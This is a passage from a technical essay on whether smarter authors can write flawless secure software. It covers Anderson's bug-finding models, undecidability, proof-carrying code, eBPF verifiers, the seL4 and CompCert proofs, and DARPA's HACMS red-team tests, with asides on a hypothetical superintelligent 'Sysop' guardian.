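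Engineers can try to estimate *p* by planting errors. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the 2008 edition of a textbook by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an example. Someone hides 100 errors in a program, and a tester finds 70 of them, along with 70 errors that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the program had about 100 errors of its own, and about 30 of those remain. According to the chapter, the real number is nearly always higher, presumably because people plant the kinds of errors they know how to look for.

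The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose all 100 flaws are buffer overflows, and there is a 90% chance that the defender has a tool that catches every one of them. Without the tool, the defender catches none. Each flaw still has a 0.9 chance of removal, as in the first row, but the chance of a breach falls from 63% to about 10%. The formula also overstates the risk if both sides learned from the same books, because the attacker will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender. It understates the risk when the attacker deliberately looks where the defender is weak.

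### Paddy and Brian

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

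With a million bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one bug in his first year. According to the paper, Brian finds 100,000, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is 10%. Those two figures don't follow from the paper's inputs. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's ten million hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the million. The paper's figures would be right for 100 million hours. The 2008 chapter repeats the story with a different attacker and gives the correct results, 10,000 bugs and 1%. The correction makes Brian's position worse, so the error doesn't weaken Anderson's conclusion.

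In the chapter's next step, Brian drafts 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises his total to 100 million hours a year. The chapter says that he will find the attacker's bug after ten years, but those billion hours would still leave a 37% chance of missing it. By then the attacker, Paddy, has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is roughly 1%. Anderson concluded that "Paddy has thermodynamics on his side".

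Brian puts in 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and has better information, so this example doesn't support the parity argument. Brian loses because there are a great many rare flaws and he has to find the particular one that Paddy has found.

On Anderson's assumptions, the expected number of bugs left after *T* hours is a million times *e* to the power −*T*/10⁹. Brian needs about 18 billion hours, or 1,800 years at his original rate, to be 99% sure that none are left. A superintelligence that could do that much work before the product shipped would beat Paddy and everyone like him, so step 5 holds in this model, although it requires an enormous lead.

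The model understates Brian's difficulty because it assumes that every bug is equally rare. In real programs, some bugs turn up in minutes and others almost never do. Testing removes the common ones first, so the remaining ones get rarer as it goes on. The 2008 chapter reports that the failure rate of large systems therefore falls only as *k*/*t*, where *t* is the testing time so far and *k* is a constant. Engineers first saw this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. They say that getting a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing.

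The security record of Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, looks similar. *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 vulnerabilities survived in its kernel before a release fixed them. The curve drops fairly steeply for the first 1,000 days and then declines slowly for 16 years or more. The plot includes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson used the same law to ask whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. If hiding the code makes every bug seven times harder to find, an attacker's next hour of searching is worth a seventh as much. But if the defenders had the same handicap, their earlier testing was also worth a seventh as much, so they left more bugs behind, and the two effects cancel.

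If both sides became seven times better at finding bugs, the improvements would presumably also cancel, so only relative ability would matter. This supports the parity argument better than anything on the mailing lists. Yet in the earlier example, raising both sides from 0.99 to 0.9999 cut the risk from 63% to 1%. The results differ because a program with 100 flaws can run out of them, while the *k*/*t* law describes a program with an almost endless supply of ever rarer ones. Evidence from real software is needed to tell which description fits it.

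Anderson considered three ways out of the trap:

- **Most bugs don't affect security.** If only 1% do, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one in a year. They would still put in far fewer hours than Brian.
- **One fix may remove many bugs.** If half the serious bugs are overflows of one kind, a new compiler might deal with them all.
- **The critical part can be small.** If security depends on only a little code, the defenders may be able to find every bug in it.

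The last two reduce the number of separate things the defender has to get right, and they don't require the defender to be smarter than the attacker.

### Testing and proof

Whatever Brian does, he tries only a sample of the program's possible behaviours and hopes that the rest are like it, whereas a proof like the one for the copying routine covers every behaviour.

Testing a sample of inputs is a worse guide to a program's security than to its ordinary reliability. Suppose a program goes wrong on one of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit inputs. Ten million random tests have about a 0.2% chance of hitting that input, and honest users will hardly ever enter it, but an attacker who reads the code may see which input it is and send it. *Computer Security*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that engineers' methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts cope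 with natural failures, but hackers work to bring about the improbable situations that the engineers were counting on not to happen.

Safety engineers struggle to confirm that software is reliable, even though they mostly don't face a malicious opponent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, who held that nobody can confirm that software meets an extremely high numerical target for reliability.

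A proof makes *n* zero for every flaw that the specification rules out, so *q* no longer matters for those flaws. The main reason programmers didn't prove their programs correct was the work involved. Someone has to write a precise specification, arrange the code so that a proof is feasible, carry out the proof, and return to it whenever the code changes. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, this confined formal methods to small, simple products, such as devices that encrypt a communications line and operating systems for smartcards. The chapter adds that proofs can contain errors and that people often prove the wrong thing.

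The US government tried to create a market for stronger assurance. From 1985 to 2000 it graded security products against a standard called the Orange Book. The top grade, A1, required a formal proof that the specification of the product's security-critical core matched the security policy, but no proof about the code. Evaluations could take two or three years, so approved products were usually a generation or two out of date, and commercial customers didn't want them. *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy*, whose author had worked on a project that followed the A1 rules, says that only a tiny fraction of security vendors bother with such evaluations.

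A smarter author would probably gain the most from proving software correct. Proofs are expensive largely because they require scarce, highly skilled labour, and a superintelligence would have plenty of that. Brian needs a lead of thousands of years because he looks for flaws one at a time, but an author who can prove the whole program correct needs no particular lead over the attacker.

### Old mistakes in new software

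The buffer overflows that let attackers into OpenSSH and OpenSSL in 2002 were familiar mistakes, better explained by the number of chances to make them than by attackers and programmers being equally intelligent. If a program copies data into a buffer in 10,000 places and its programmers get the length check right 99.9% of the time, they will leave about ten overflows. An attacker doesn't have to be cleverer than the programmers to exploit one. Steps 1 and 2 of the parity argument are enough to explain a break-in like these.

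Yudkowsky had offered an explanation of this sort in September 2000, when asked whether computer viruses might arise inside the Sysop. He compared human programmers to blind painters who work pixel by pixel. Changing one pixel can ruin what they make, whereas the *Mona Lisa* would still be the *Mona Lisa* after such a change. He thought viruses were "strictly problems of the human level". Like his 1998 remarks about narrow human attention, this explanation fits the 2002 holes much better than parity does, but it doesn't show that a better-suited mind would leave no holes. Yudkowsky also had no detailed account of how the Sysop would resist a hostile superintelligence living inside it. His best answer was that "we should politely ask the Sysop not to be evilly exploitable".

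People make careless mistakes even when they have no opponent. Anderson estimated that the first edition of his textbook contained about three dozen errors of substance. After seven years and 25,000 copies, people had found sixteen, including wrong formulae and a cryptographer whose first name was given as "Prince".

The number of flaws in a program is the rate at which its author makes mistakes multiplied by the number of opportunities to make them. A smarter author should make mistakes far less often, but one who makes them a thousand times less often and writes a thousand times as much code leaves as many flaws as before.

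Programmers of ordinary ability could already have prevented overflows by using a memory-safe language, which removes those 10,000 opportunities for error. Even so, progress was slow. In 2001 Anderson thought a new compiler might remove all stack overflows, the most common kind. By 2008 he wrote in his chapter that it had taken many years to "sort-of-not-quite fix" them.

Encryption is a further problem for the parity argument. C2 Wiki's *Computer Security Isa Labor Race*, an unsigned debate among programmers from February 2008, opens with the claim that defenders must do roughly as much work as their attackers. Another contributor replies that good encryption makes the attacker's work grow exponentially while the defender's grows only linearly. Doubling a key from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the number of keys to try by about 18 billion billion. Unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut,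 a defender can keep out a far larger number of equally intelligent people. The same contributor thought attackers win by looking for gaps in a defence rather than breaking through it. The 2002 attacks on OpenSSL fit that description, since the attackers didn't need to break its encryption.

### Who pays for the flaw?

Bad incentives may explain why ordinary programmers didn't avoid the most common flaws, even if they could have. Anderson argued that such incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical difficulty does, and his comparison of cash-machine fraud across countries is close to a natural experiment. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered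 epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

The comparison covers only a few countries, and cash-machine fraud isn't only a software problem. Still, the results differed greatly, and it seems unlikely that this was because American bank engineers were much cleverer or American thieves much duller.

Anderson gave several reasons why software companies, too, have weak incentives to make their products secure. A program such as a word processor is worth more to each user when many other people use it, so the first product to become popular may take the whole market. It is then rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers to a new operating system. Some of the harm from an insecure computer also falls on people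 other than its owner. People might pay $100 to protect their own computers, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop an attacker from using them against Amazon.

Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't tell good security from bad. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends heavily on security is like the owner of a good car. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), from the next edition of Anderson's textbook, says that security has had this problem for generations, and cites an 1853 book on locksmithing.

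None of this explains the 2002 holes very well, because OpenSSH and OpenSSL were free and their developers weren't racing to capture a market. Free-riding is a likelier cause, since each user benefits from other people's checking and so has a reason to leave it to them. Anderson cites an analysis by the economist Hal Varian, who found that people in this position always put in less effort than would be best for the group.

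Greater intelligence doesn't remove bad incentives. A superintelligence that sold software to people who couldn't judge it might also do better by shipping early. It would have less reason to do so if secure software took it hardly any more work to write. A machine-checked proof might help buyers judge the software, since they can run the proof checker without trusting the seller, but they would still have to judge whether the specification asked for the right things. A superintelligence writing software for its own use would have good reason to be careful, because it would bear the losses itself.

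### Repairs and new versions

The pace of change, which Newstrom blamed, explains why the total number of flaws doesn't keep shrinking, though it doesn't explain the 2002 holes. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers forever. The breach formula leaves out this advantage, which takes effect once users have installed the patch. If programmers changed a program only to repair it, *n* would fall year after year.

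But people keep changing programs, and repairs can go wrong. As a rule of thumb, according to the 2008 chapter, rewriting code brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests catch them. The chapter also describes how a product can reach an equilibrium in which new bugs arrive as fast as the developers remove old ones. For example, if each year's release adds 1,000 flaws and the developers then remove half of all the flaws present, the number left after each clean-up settles at 1,000.

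A smarter author who removed 99% of the flaws each year would get the number down to about ten. That is a hundred times better and might be enough against Paddy, but to reach zero and stay there, the author would have to prove each change safe before releasing it.

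## Do the limits of logic rule out flawless software?

Sandberg doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could prove everything safe, because he thought it was logically impossible. He made the argument twice, in different forms.

In August 2001 Sandberg applied it to the Sysop, the proposed guardian of civilization. He expected some threats to be *undecidable*, meaning that no finite amount of computing could establish whether they were dangerous. The Sysop would have to either confine civilization to the small range of technologies and cultures it could fully check or let some undecidable risks through.

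Sandberg's September 2002 version covered security in general. He described an idealised security system as a program that reads an input and outputs a single bit, "allowed" or "disallowed". The input might be a cryptographic key, a design for a nanomachine, or a program to be run. He argued that if the system gives the right answer for every legal input, it can allow only a finite set of them. If it accepts arbitrarily complex inputs, he argued, it must be either inconsistent, which he equated with bad security, or incomplete, in which case some inputs make it freeze.

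The first half of this is too strong. A filter that allows every message made only of letters gives the right answer for infinitely many messages and never freezes. Keys aren't a problem either, since a lock only has to compare the key with a stored one. Problems arise when the right answer depends on what the input would do if somebody ran or built it.

### What Turing and Rice proved

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program and input.

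Suppose somebody has written a program, Halts(*p*, *x*), that correctly determines whether any program *p* stops on any input *x*. They can then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program *p* and uses Halts to check whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts returns yes and stops if Halts returns no. Now they run Contrary on its own text. If Halts returns yes, meaning that Contrary stops, Contrary loops forever. If Halts returns no, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

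The same trick works for security. Suppose a checker, Safe(*t*), always determines correctly whether program *t* leaves the administrator record alone. To find out whether *p* stops on *x*, someone could write a program *t* with two steps:

1. Run *p* on *x* in a sealed area of memory, from which it can't reach the administrator record.
2. Set the administrator record to 1.

This program changes the record if *p* stops on *x*, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1951. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

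Greater intelligence doesn't help, at least for a mind that runs on a computer, because the theorems cover every procedure that a computer can carry out. But they only rule out a procedure that judges *all* programs correctly. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe.

Garfinkel (2003), in *Ruling over unruly programs*, a column for corporate security managers, concluded from Turing's work that nobody could prove a program from Microsoft or Adobe free of exploitable bugs. A reader, Kostadin Koruchev, replied that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and "nobody cares about arbitrary program". Koruchev was right. Proving that Microsoft Word has no flaws may well be hopeless, but that would be because Word is enormous and its programmers didn't write it with a proof in mind. Undecidability also doesn't explain the holes that had alarmed Dai the year before,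 since a program can check the length of a message without solving the halting problem.

### Could the Sysop simulate whatever it met?

Atkins replied to Sandberg the same day in 2001 and asked for an example of an undecidable threat. Atkins thought the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it, unless it was "bigger" than the Sysop.

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real machines don't have. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, a large enough simulator could run the program until it stopped or repeated a state, which would reveal everything the program will ever do.

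But the wait could be extremely long. A program with just 16 bytes of memory has 2¹²⁸ possible states, and a simulator running a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years to go through them all. An uploaded mind would have far more memory.

Outside input makes simulation even weaker, because a mind responds to everything it reads or hears, and each simulation follows only one sequence of inputs. Simulation is therefore a kind of testing, with the same weakness as Brian's, so a guardian needs a proof to be certain.

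### The author can choose the program

An author is in a much better position than a guardian, because the author can write the program and the proof together and avoid programs that are hard to reason about. Consider a program that keeps ten tallies, numbered 0 to 9, in an array. It starts with a positive whole number *n* and repeats these steps until *n* is 1:

- Divide *n* by 10, take the remainder, and add one to the tally with that number.
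- If *n* is even, halve it. If *n* is odd, replace it with 3*n* + 1.

Whether this loop stops for every starting number is the Collatz problem, a famous question that mathematicians failed to solve for decades. But the array index is a remainder after division by 10, so it is always between 0 and 9, which proves that the program never writes outside its array, whether or not the loop ends. The programmer does have to make sure that a very large *n* can't wrap round to a negative number, because in many languages the remainder would then be negative too. If the program also has to stop, the programmer can add a counter that ends the loop after a million passes.

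An author can do something similar with any program by making it check the address before every write and halt if the address is out of bounds. It is then easy to prove that the program stays within bounds. If the original program never wrote out of bounds, the checked version gives the same results, only more slowly. For a policy of this kind, undecidability leads to slower programs but doesn't rule out any useful ones.

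This works because the check only has to recognise a forbidden step just before it happens, and doesn't have to predict anything. Schneider tried to characterise exactly which policies such a monitor can enforce. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) showed that the class of enforceable policies, as earlier work had defined it, included some that no monitor could enforce, so the definition needed some repair. A monitor can easily enforce bans on particular actions, but enforcing secrecy is much harder.

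### A gate that requires a proof

A system that runs other people's programs can't choose what they send, so it does face Sandberg's dilemma. It can avoid the dilemma by being deliberately incomplete and refusing any program that arrives without a checkable proof of safety. Sandberg assumed that an incomplete system would freeze on some inputs, but refusing those inputs prevents that.

Necula and Lee (1996), two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, had built such a gate before either of Sandberg's posts. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, they called their method *proof-carrying code* and tried it on packet filters, small programs that inspect each packet of data arriving from the network and select the ones an application needs. Filters run fastest inside the operating-system kernel, where a bad one could do great damage.

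The kernel first publishes a safety policy. In this case, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It could jump only forwards within its own code, so it couldn't loop. The filter's author writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both to the kernel. The kernel itself then derives from the code what the proof must establish, including a condition for every read and write, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

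For example, the policy let a filter read the packet at position *i* only if *i* was a multiple of 8 and less than the packet's length. The kernel guaranteed that every packet was at least 64 bytes long, so a read at position 8 was easy to prove safe. But one of the four filters looked for a field whose position depended on a byte that the packet's sender controls. That position could be as high as 76, beyond the end of a 64-byte packet. Whoever writes such a filter has to include a comparison with the packet's length, because without it there is no valid proof that the filter follows the policy.

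Necula and Lee's proof checker was only about five pages of C code and took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds per filter. The filters could then run with no further checks, about ten times faster than filters that the kernel interpreted and checked as they ran. If an attacker altered the code or the proof in transit, the kernel would either reject the package or accept a program that still obeyed the policy.

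This doesn't conflict with Turing or Rice, because the gate only checks the finite number of steps in a proof, rather than deciding for itself whether the program is safe. Whoever sends the program has the harder job of producing the proof. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains that for a program with loops, the sender also has to supply *invariants*, statements that are true on every pass through the loop, such as "the index is between 0 and 9". Necula and Lee regarded the difficulty of producing proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

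Proof-carrying code also weakens Sandberg's objection that a guardian would have to grow more complex whenever anything else in society did. Atkins had replied that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex being it governed. It may not need even that much intelligence, since a very simple checker can confirm a proof that only a far greater mind could have found. The checker also doesn't have to run the program to judge it, which helps address Sandberg's fear that the Sysop might be harmed by a threat it met while looking for threats.

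The gate will always reject some safe programs, however clever their authors are. Suppose instead that every safe program had a proof that the gate would accept. Someone could then run two searches side by side on any program. One would go through all possible proofs, shortest first, looking for one that shows the program is safe. The other would simulate the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, looking for a violation. One search would always succeed, so together they would form the checker Safe, which can't exist. So some safe programs have no proof that the gate would accept, and Sandberg was right that a fully general gate has to be incomplete.

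### What the refusals cost

Linux's eBPF system, which lets people load small programs into the kernel, is a practical example. A component called the verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be safe. It normally works without a proof from the program's author, and it rejects some programs that are very easy to prove safe.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. A program writes *u* bytes at the start of the buffer, then at most 800 − *u* bytes immediately after them. The second write can't go past the end, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting position and length separately. It calculates that each is between 0 and 800, adds the two maximums to get 1,600, and rejects the program. A 33-step, 852-byte proof is enough to correct this.

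Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding proofs of this kind to Linux. When the verifier could not prove a condition, it would send the condition to a large solver outside the kernel and check the proof that came back, so nobody would have to trust the solver. In Sun's tests, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Better reasoning removed most of these rejections, so the limits of logic had not caused them.

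Meanwhile, programmers have had to rewrite safe code so that the verifier would accept it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 such changes in the histories of popular eBPF projects. The most common change was to break up or simplify a program that was too complex for the verifier. The developers of one data cache had to split it into seven programs, although in principle it needed only two.

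Rex, the alternative that Jia and colleagues built, does not use the verifier. Programmers write in the safe part of Rust, and the system checks some things while the program runs. For example, it uses a timer to end any program that runs too long, so there is no need to determine in advance whether the program would stop. However, both eBPF and Rex are now meant to catch mistakes by users who already have full control of the machine, not to stop hostile outsiders.

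Refusals would matter much more for a Sysop. A Linux programmer can rewrite a rejected program, but an uploaded person who rewrote their own mind to satisfy a proof checker would run some risk of becoming someone else. A proof that a mind will never choose to hurt anybody is also hard to imagine, since its choices depend on everything it will ever learn. A Sysop that required such a proof would have to turn nearly everybody away.

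The Sysop could instead run the mind without a proof and check each of its requests, which works however unpredictable the mind is. But checking requests doesn't help when the harm would come from their distant consequences. Suppose an inhabitant asks to build a new kind of nanomachine. The Sysop can't wait for a forbidden step, because by then the machine may have copied itself across a planet. Unless someone can prove the design harmless, the Sysop has to refuse it or accept some risk. In cases like this, the choice Sandberg described in 2001 is real, although the confinement is looser than he suggested, because there can be infinitely many provably safe designs and inhabitants could keep adding to the known ones by finding new proofs.

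### Who checks the logic?

A gate that relies on proofs also relies on the logic those proofs use. An *inconsistent* logic, meaning one that can prove both a statement and its opposite, can prove anything, including that a program which overwrites the administrator record is safe. We would therefore like a proof that the logic is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but then the stronger system's consistency is in question, so even a superintelligence would have to take the consistency of some system on trust.

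This is less of a loss than it sounds. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency, so a system's proof that it is consistent would not be reassuring anyway. An attacker also can't exploit the absence of a proof. They would need an actual contradiction, and mathematicians have found none in about a century of working in the standard systems. Even if somebody found a contradiction in the more exotic parts of mathematics, the proof about the copying routine would probably survive, because it relies on little more than comparisons between small whole numbers.

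Gödel's theorem is a bigger problem for a system that replaces parts of itself. Before a Sysop installed a new gate, it might want to prove that everything the new gate will accept is safe. If the new gate uses the same logic as the old one, the logic would have to prove its own reliability, which the theorem prevents. But the Sysop could prove that the new gate accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. The new gate would then be as trustworthy as the old one, and only a move to a stronger logic would require additional trust.

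In practice, the parts people have to trust are much more mundane. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker that Sun had proposed for Linux, some of which would let a forged proof through, and they wrote a replacement with its own machine-checked proof. They list six things that users of the replacement still have to trust, including the C compiler, the description of how the kernel's own functions behave, and the part of Linux that works out which condition needs proving. An ordinary mistake in any of these is far more likely to make the gate fail than a contradiction in arithmetic is.

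## How secure is the software that people have proved correct?

When Dai asked in 2002 why people couldn't write secure software, nobody had proved a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel correct. A group at UCLA had tried in the 1970s. In five person-years it finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. An Australian team completed the first such proof, for a kernel called seL4, on 29 July 2009, according to the project's history. The team's members were presumably no smarter than the best attackers, so seL4 is a good test of whether an author must be much smarter than attackers to keep them out.

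A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one flaw in it can undo every protection in the programs that run on it. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps only the functions that need this access and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The kernel takes 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for the fastest hand-tuned kernel the team measured.

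### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker that also helps people build proofs. The descriptions differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next.

1. The *abstract specification* (4,900 lines) states what the kernel does and leaves open how. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or let the processor idle.
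2. The *executable specification* (13,000 lines) fills in the method. Its scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready program. The team wrote this version as a working prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and translated it into Isabelle automatically.
3. The *C code* does the same job with pointers and arrays. Programmers wrote it by hand, and the team loaded it into Isabelle together with an exact account of what each C construct means.

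A *refinement proof* establishes that a lower description never does anything that the one above it forbids. The team defined a relation *R* that says when a state *s* of the C code matches a state *σ* of the specification, for example when the queues in memory hold the right programs. They then proved the following for every step the kernel can take:

If *R*(*σ*, *s*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, then the specification allows a move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*σ*′, *s*′) holds.

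If the two start in matching states, they still match after every step. The team proved this between the C code and the executable specification, and between the executable and abstract specifications, so it also holds between the C code and the abstract specification. In Dullien's terms, the real kernel never reaches a state that has no counterpart in its ideal machine.

The team spent most of its effort on invariants, statements that are true before and after every call to the kernel, and proved more than 150 of them. For example, when the kernel reuses a piece of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to the old contents. The code checks this by looking at one nearby pointer, and the team used a long chain of invariants to prove that this quick check rules out leftover references anywhere in the system.

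The proof assumes almost nothing about users. Their programs may change any memory they can reach, in any way, between calls to the kernel. The proof therefore covers everything a superintelligence could do if it could only make calls to the kernel. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no call can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

Before the team began proving the C code correct, student projects and a port to Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, because the students weren't looking for flaws, but it suggests that ordinary use misses many simple mistakes.

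Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answer that the abstract specification is easier to reason about, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

### Secrets, machine code and assumptions

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team went on to prove that the kernel enforces security policies. The first of these proofs covered *integrity*, meaning that a program can change only what the access policy lets it change. It took just over seven person-months, because the team could prove integrity for the short abstract specification and rely on the refinement proof to extend the result to the C code.

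*Confidentiality* took more than five times as long because the specification permitted leaks, as it did with the copying routine that could leak eleven bytes of somebody else's message. The specification let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run. A kernel could therefore satisfy it while picking according to one user's secret, and another user could learn the secret by watching the scheduler's choices. The team spent about 20 person-months changing the scheduler, removing such free choices from the specification and repairing the earlier proofs. The confidentiality proof took another 20. It exposed possible leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years, and whoever sets up a system has to configure the kernel to close them.

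Proving that the compiled machine code does what the C code means took a further two person-years. After that, the seL4 proofs no longer depended on the compiler being correct. In 2014 they still depended on the kernel managing the processor's caches correctly, as well as on the hardware, start-up code and assembly code mentioned earlier. The confidentiality proof makes further assumptions about hardware.

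The developers have since extended the proofs to more processors. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* announces one such extension, to the open processor design RISC-V, and other work extended the RISC-V proof to machine code. In a 2024 status talk, the seL4 project reported that 18 of 32 configurations were verified. By July 2026, Proofcraft, a verification company, had proved the functional correctness of the kernel's real-time version on RISC-V, according to seL4's news page.

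seL4's proofs still have important gaps. Its *Verified Configurations*, as it stood in May 2026, lists as unverified the start-up code, the debugging interfaces and the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones, were still in progress. No proof covers the version that runs on several processor cores at once, and the developers acknowledge in seL4's list of caveats that this version may contain ordinary C defects. Protection against timing leaks is also unfinished, and *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards a proof.

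Making a kernel small isn't enough by itself. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. One version of INTEGRITY did come with a proof, but it concerned a handwritten model of the kernel, which people had connected to the real code only by careful informal argument. (The flaws weren't necessarily in that version.)

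### Six years of random programs

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, wrote and proved correct in about three person-years. He proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. Compilers are also unusually easy to test, because a tester can compile the same program with several of them and check that the results behave the same way.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to find compiler bugs. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong. Each program must have only one correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined and be careful with another 52.

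Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. Of the reports, 79 were for GCC and 202 for LLVM, the most widely used of the compilers.

The team found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads the C program and which Leroy hadn't verified. One of them made the compiler treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit in 16 bits. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

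Csmith found bugs in the middle part of every compiler tested except CompCert, even after about six years of processor time. This part rearranges programs to make them faster, and Leroy had verified CompCert's version of it. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs.

However, a random tester can stop finding bugs while many remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found large numbers of them, because Csmith's programs never exercised some parts of those compilers. Csmith's failure to find middle-end bugs in CompCert is therefore weaker evidence than the contrast with the other compilers tested, where the same tool, with the same gaps in coverage, kept finding them.

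Csmith later found cases in which CompCert's back end stopped with an internal error, according to a response to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These cases don't contradict the proof, which guarantees that any output is correct but not that CompCert will produce output. For security, this is a good way to fail, since it leaves no compiled program to attack.

### A helicopter with hostile software on board

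DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a professional "red team" try to break into working vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Neither the seL4 proof nor Csmith had involved an attack on a working system. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) sets out the threat model. The attackers had all the source code and design documents but couldn't touch the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

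The red team first had six weeks with each unmodified vehicle and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. Much of it was written in a new language that prevents memory errors, so the guarantee for many of those lines was closer to the class claim than to a full proof like seL4's. The engineers also proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter and couldn't break in.

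The second round was a harder test. The quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter called the Little Bird each now carried a computer running seL4 with two compartments. One held the security-critical software, including communication with the ground. The other held Linux and a camera application, both unverified. The organisers gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

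In six weeks the attackers could not get out of that compartment or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

Fisher and colleagues had helped run the programme, so they had some reason to present it favourably. The red team's account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), agrees that the builders achieved "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope. Others arose because people misunderstood which guarantees the tools gave them.

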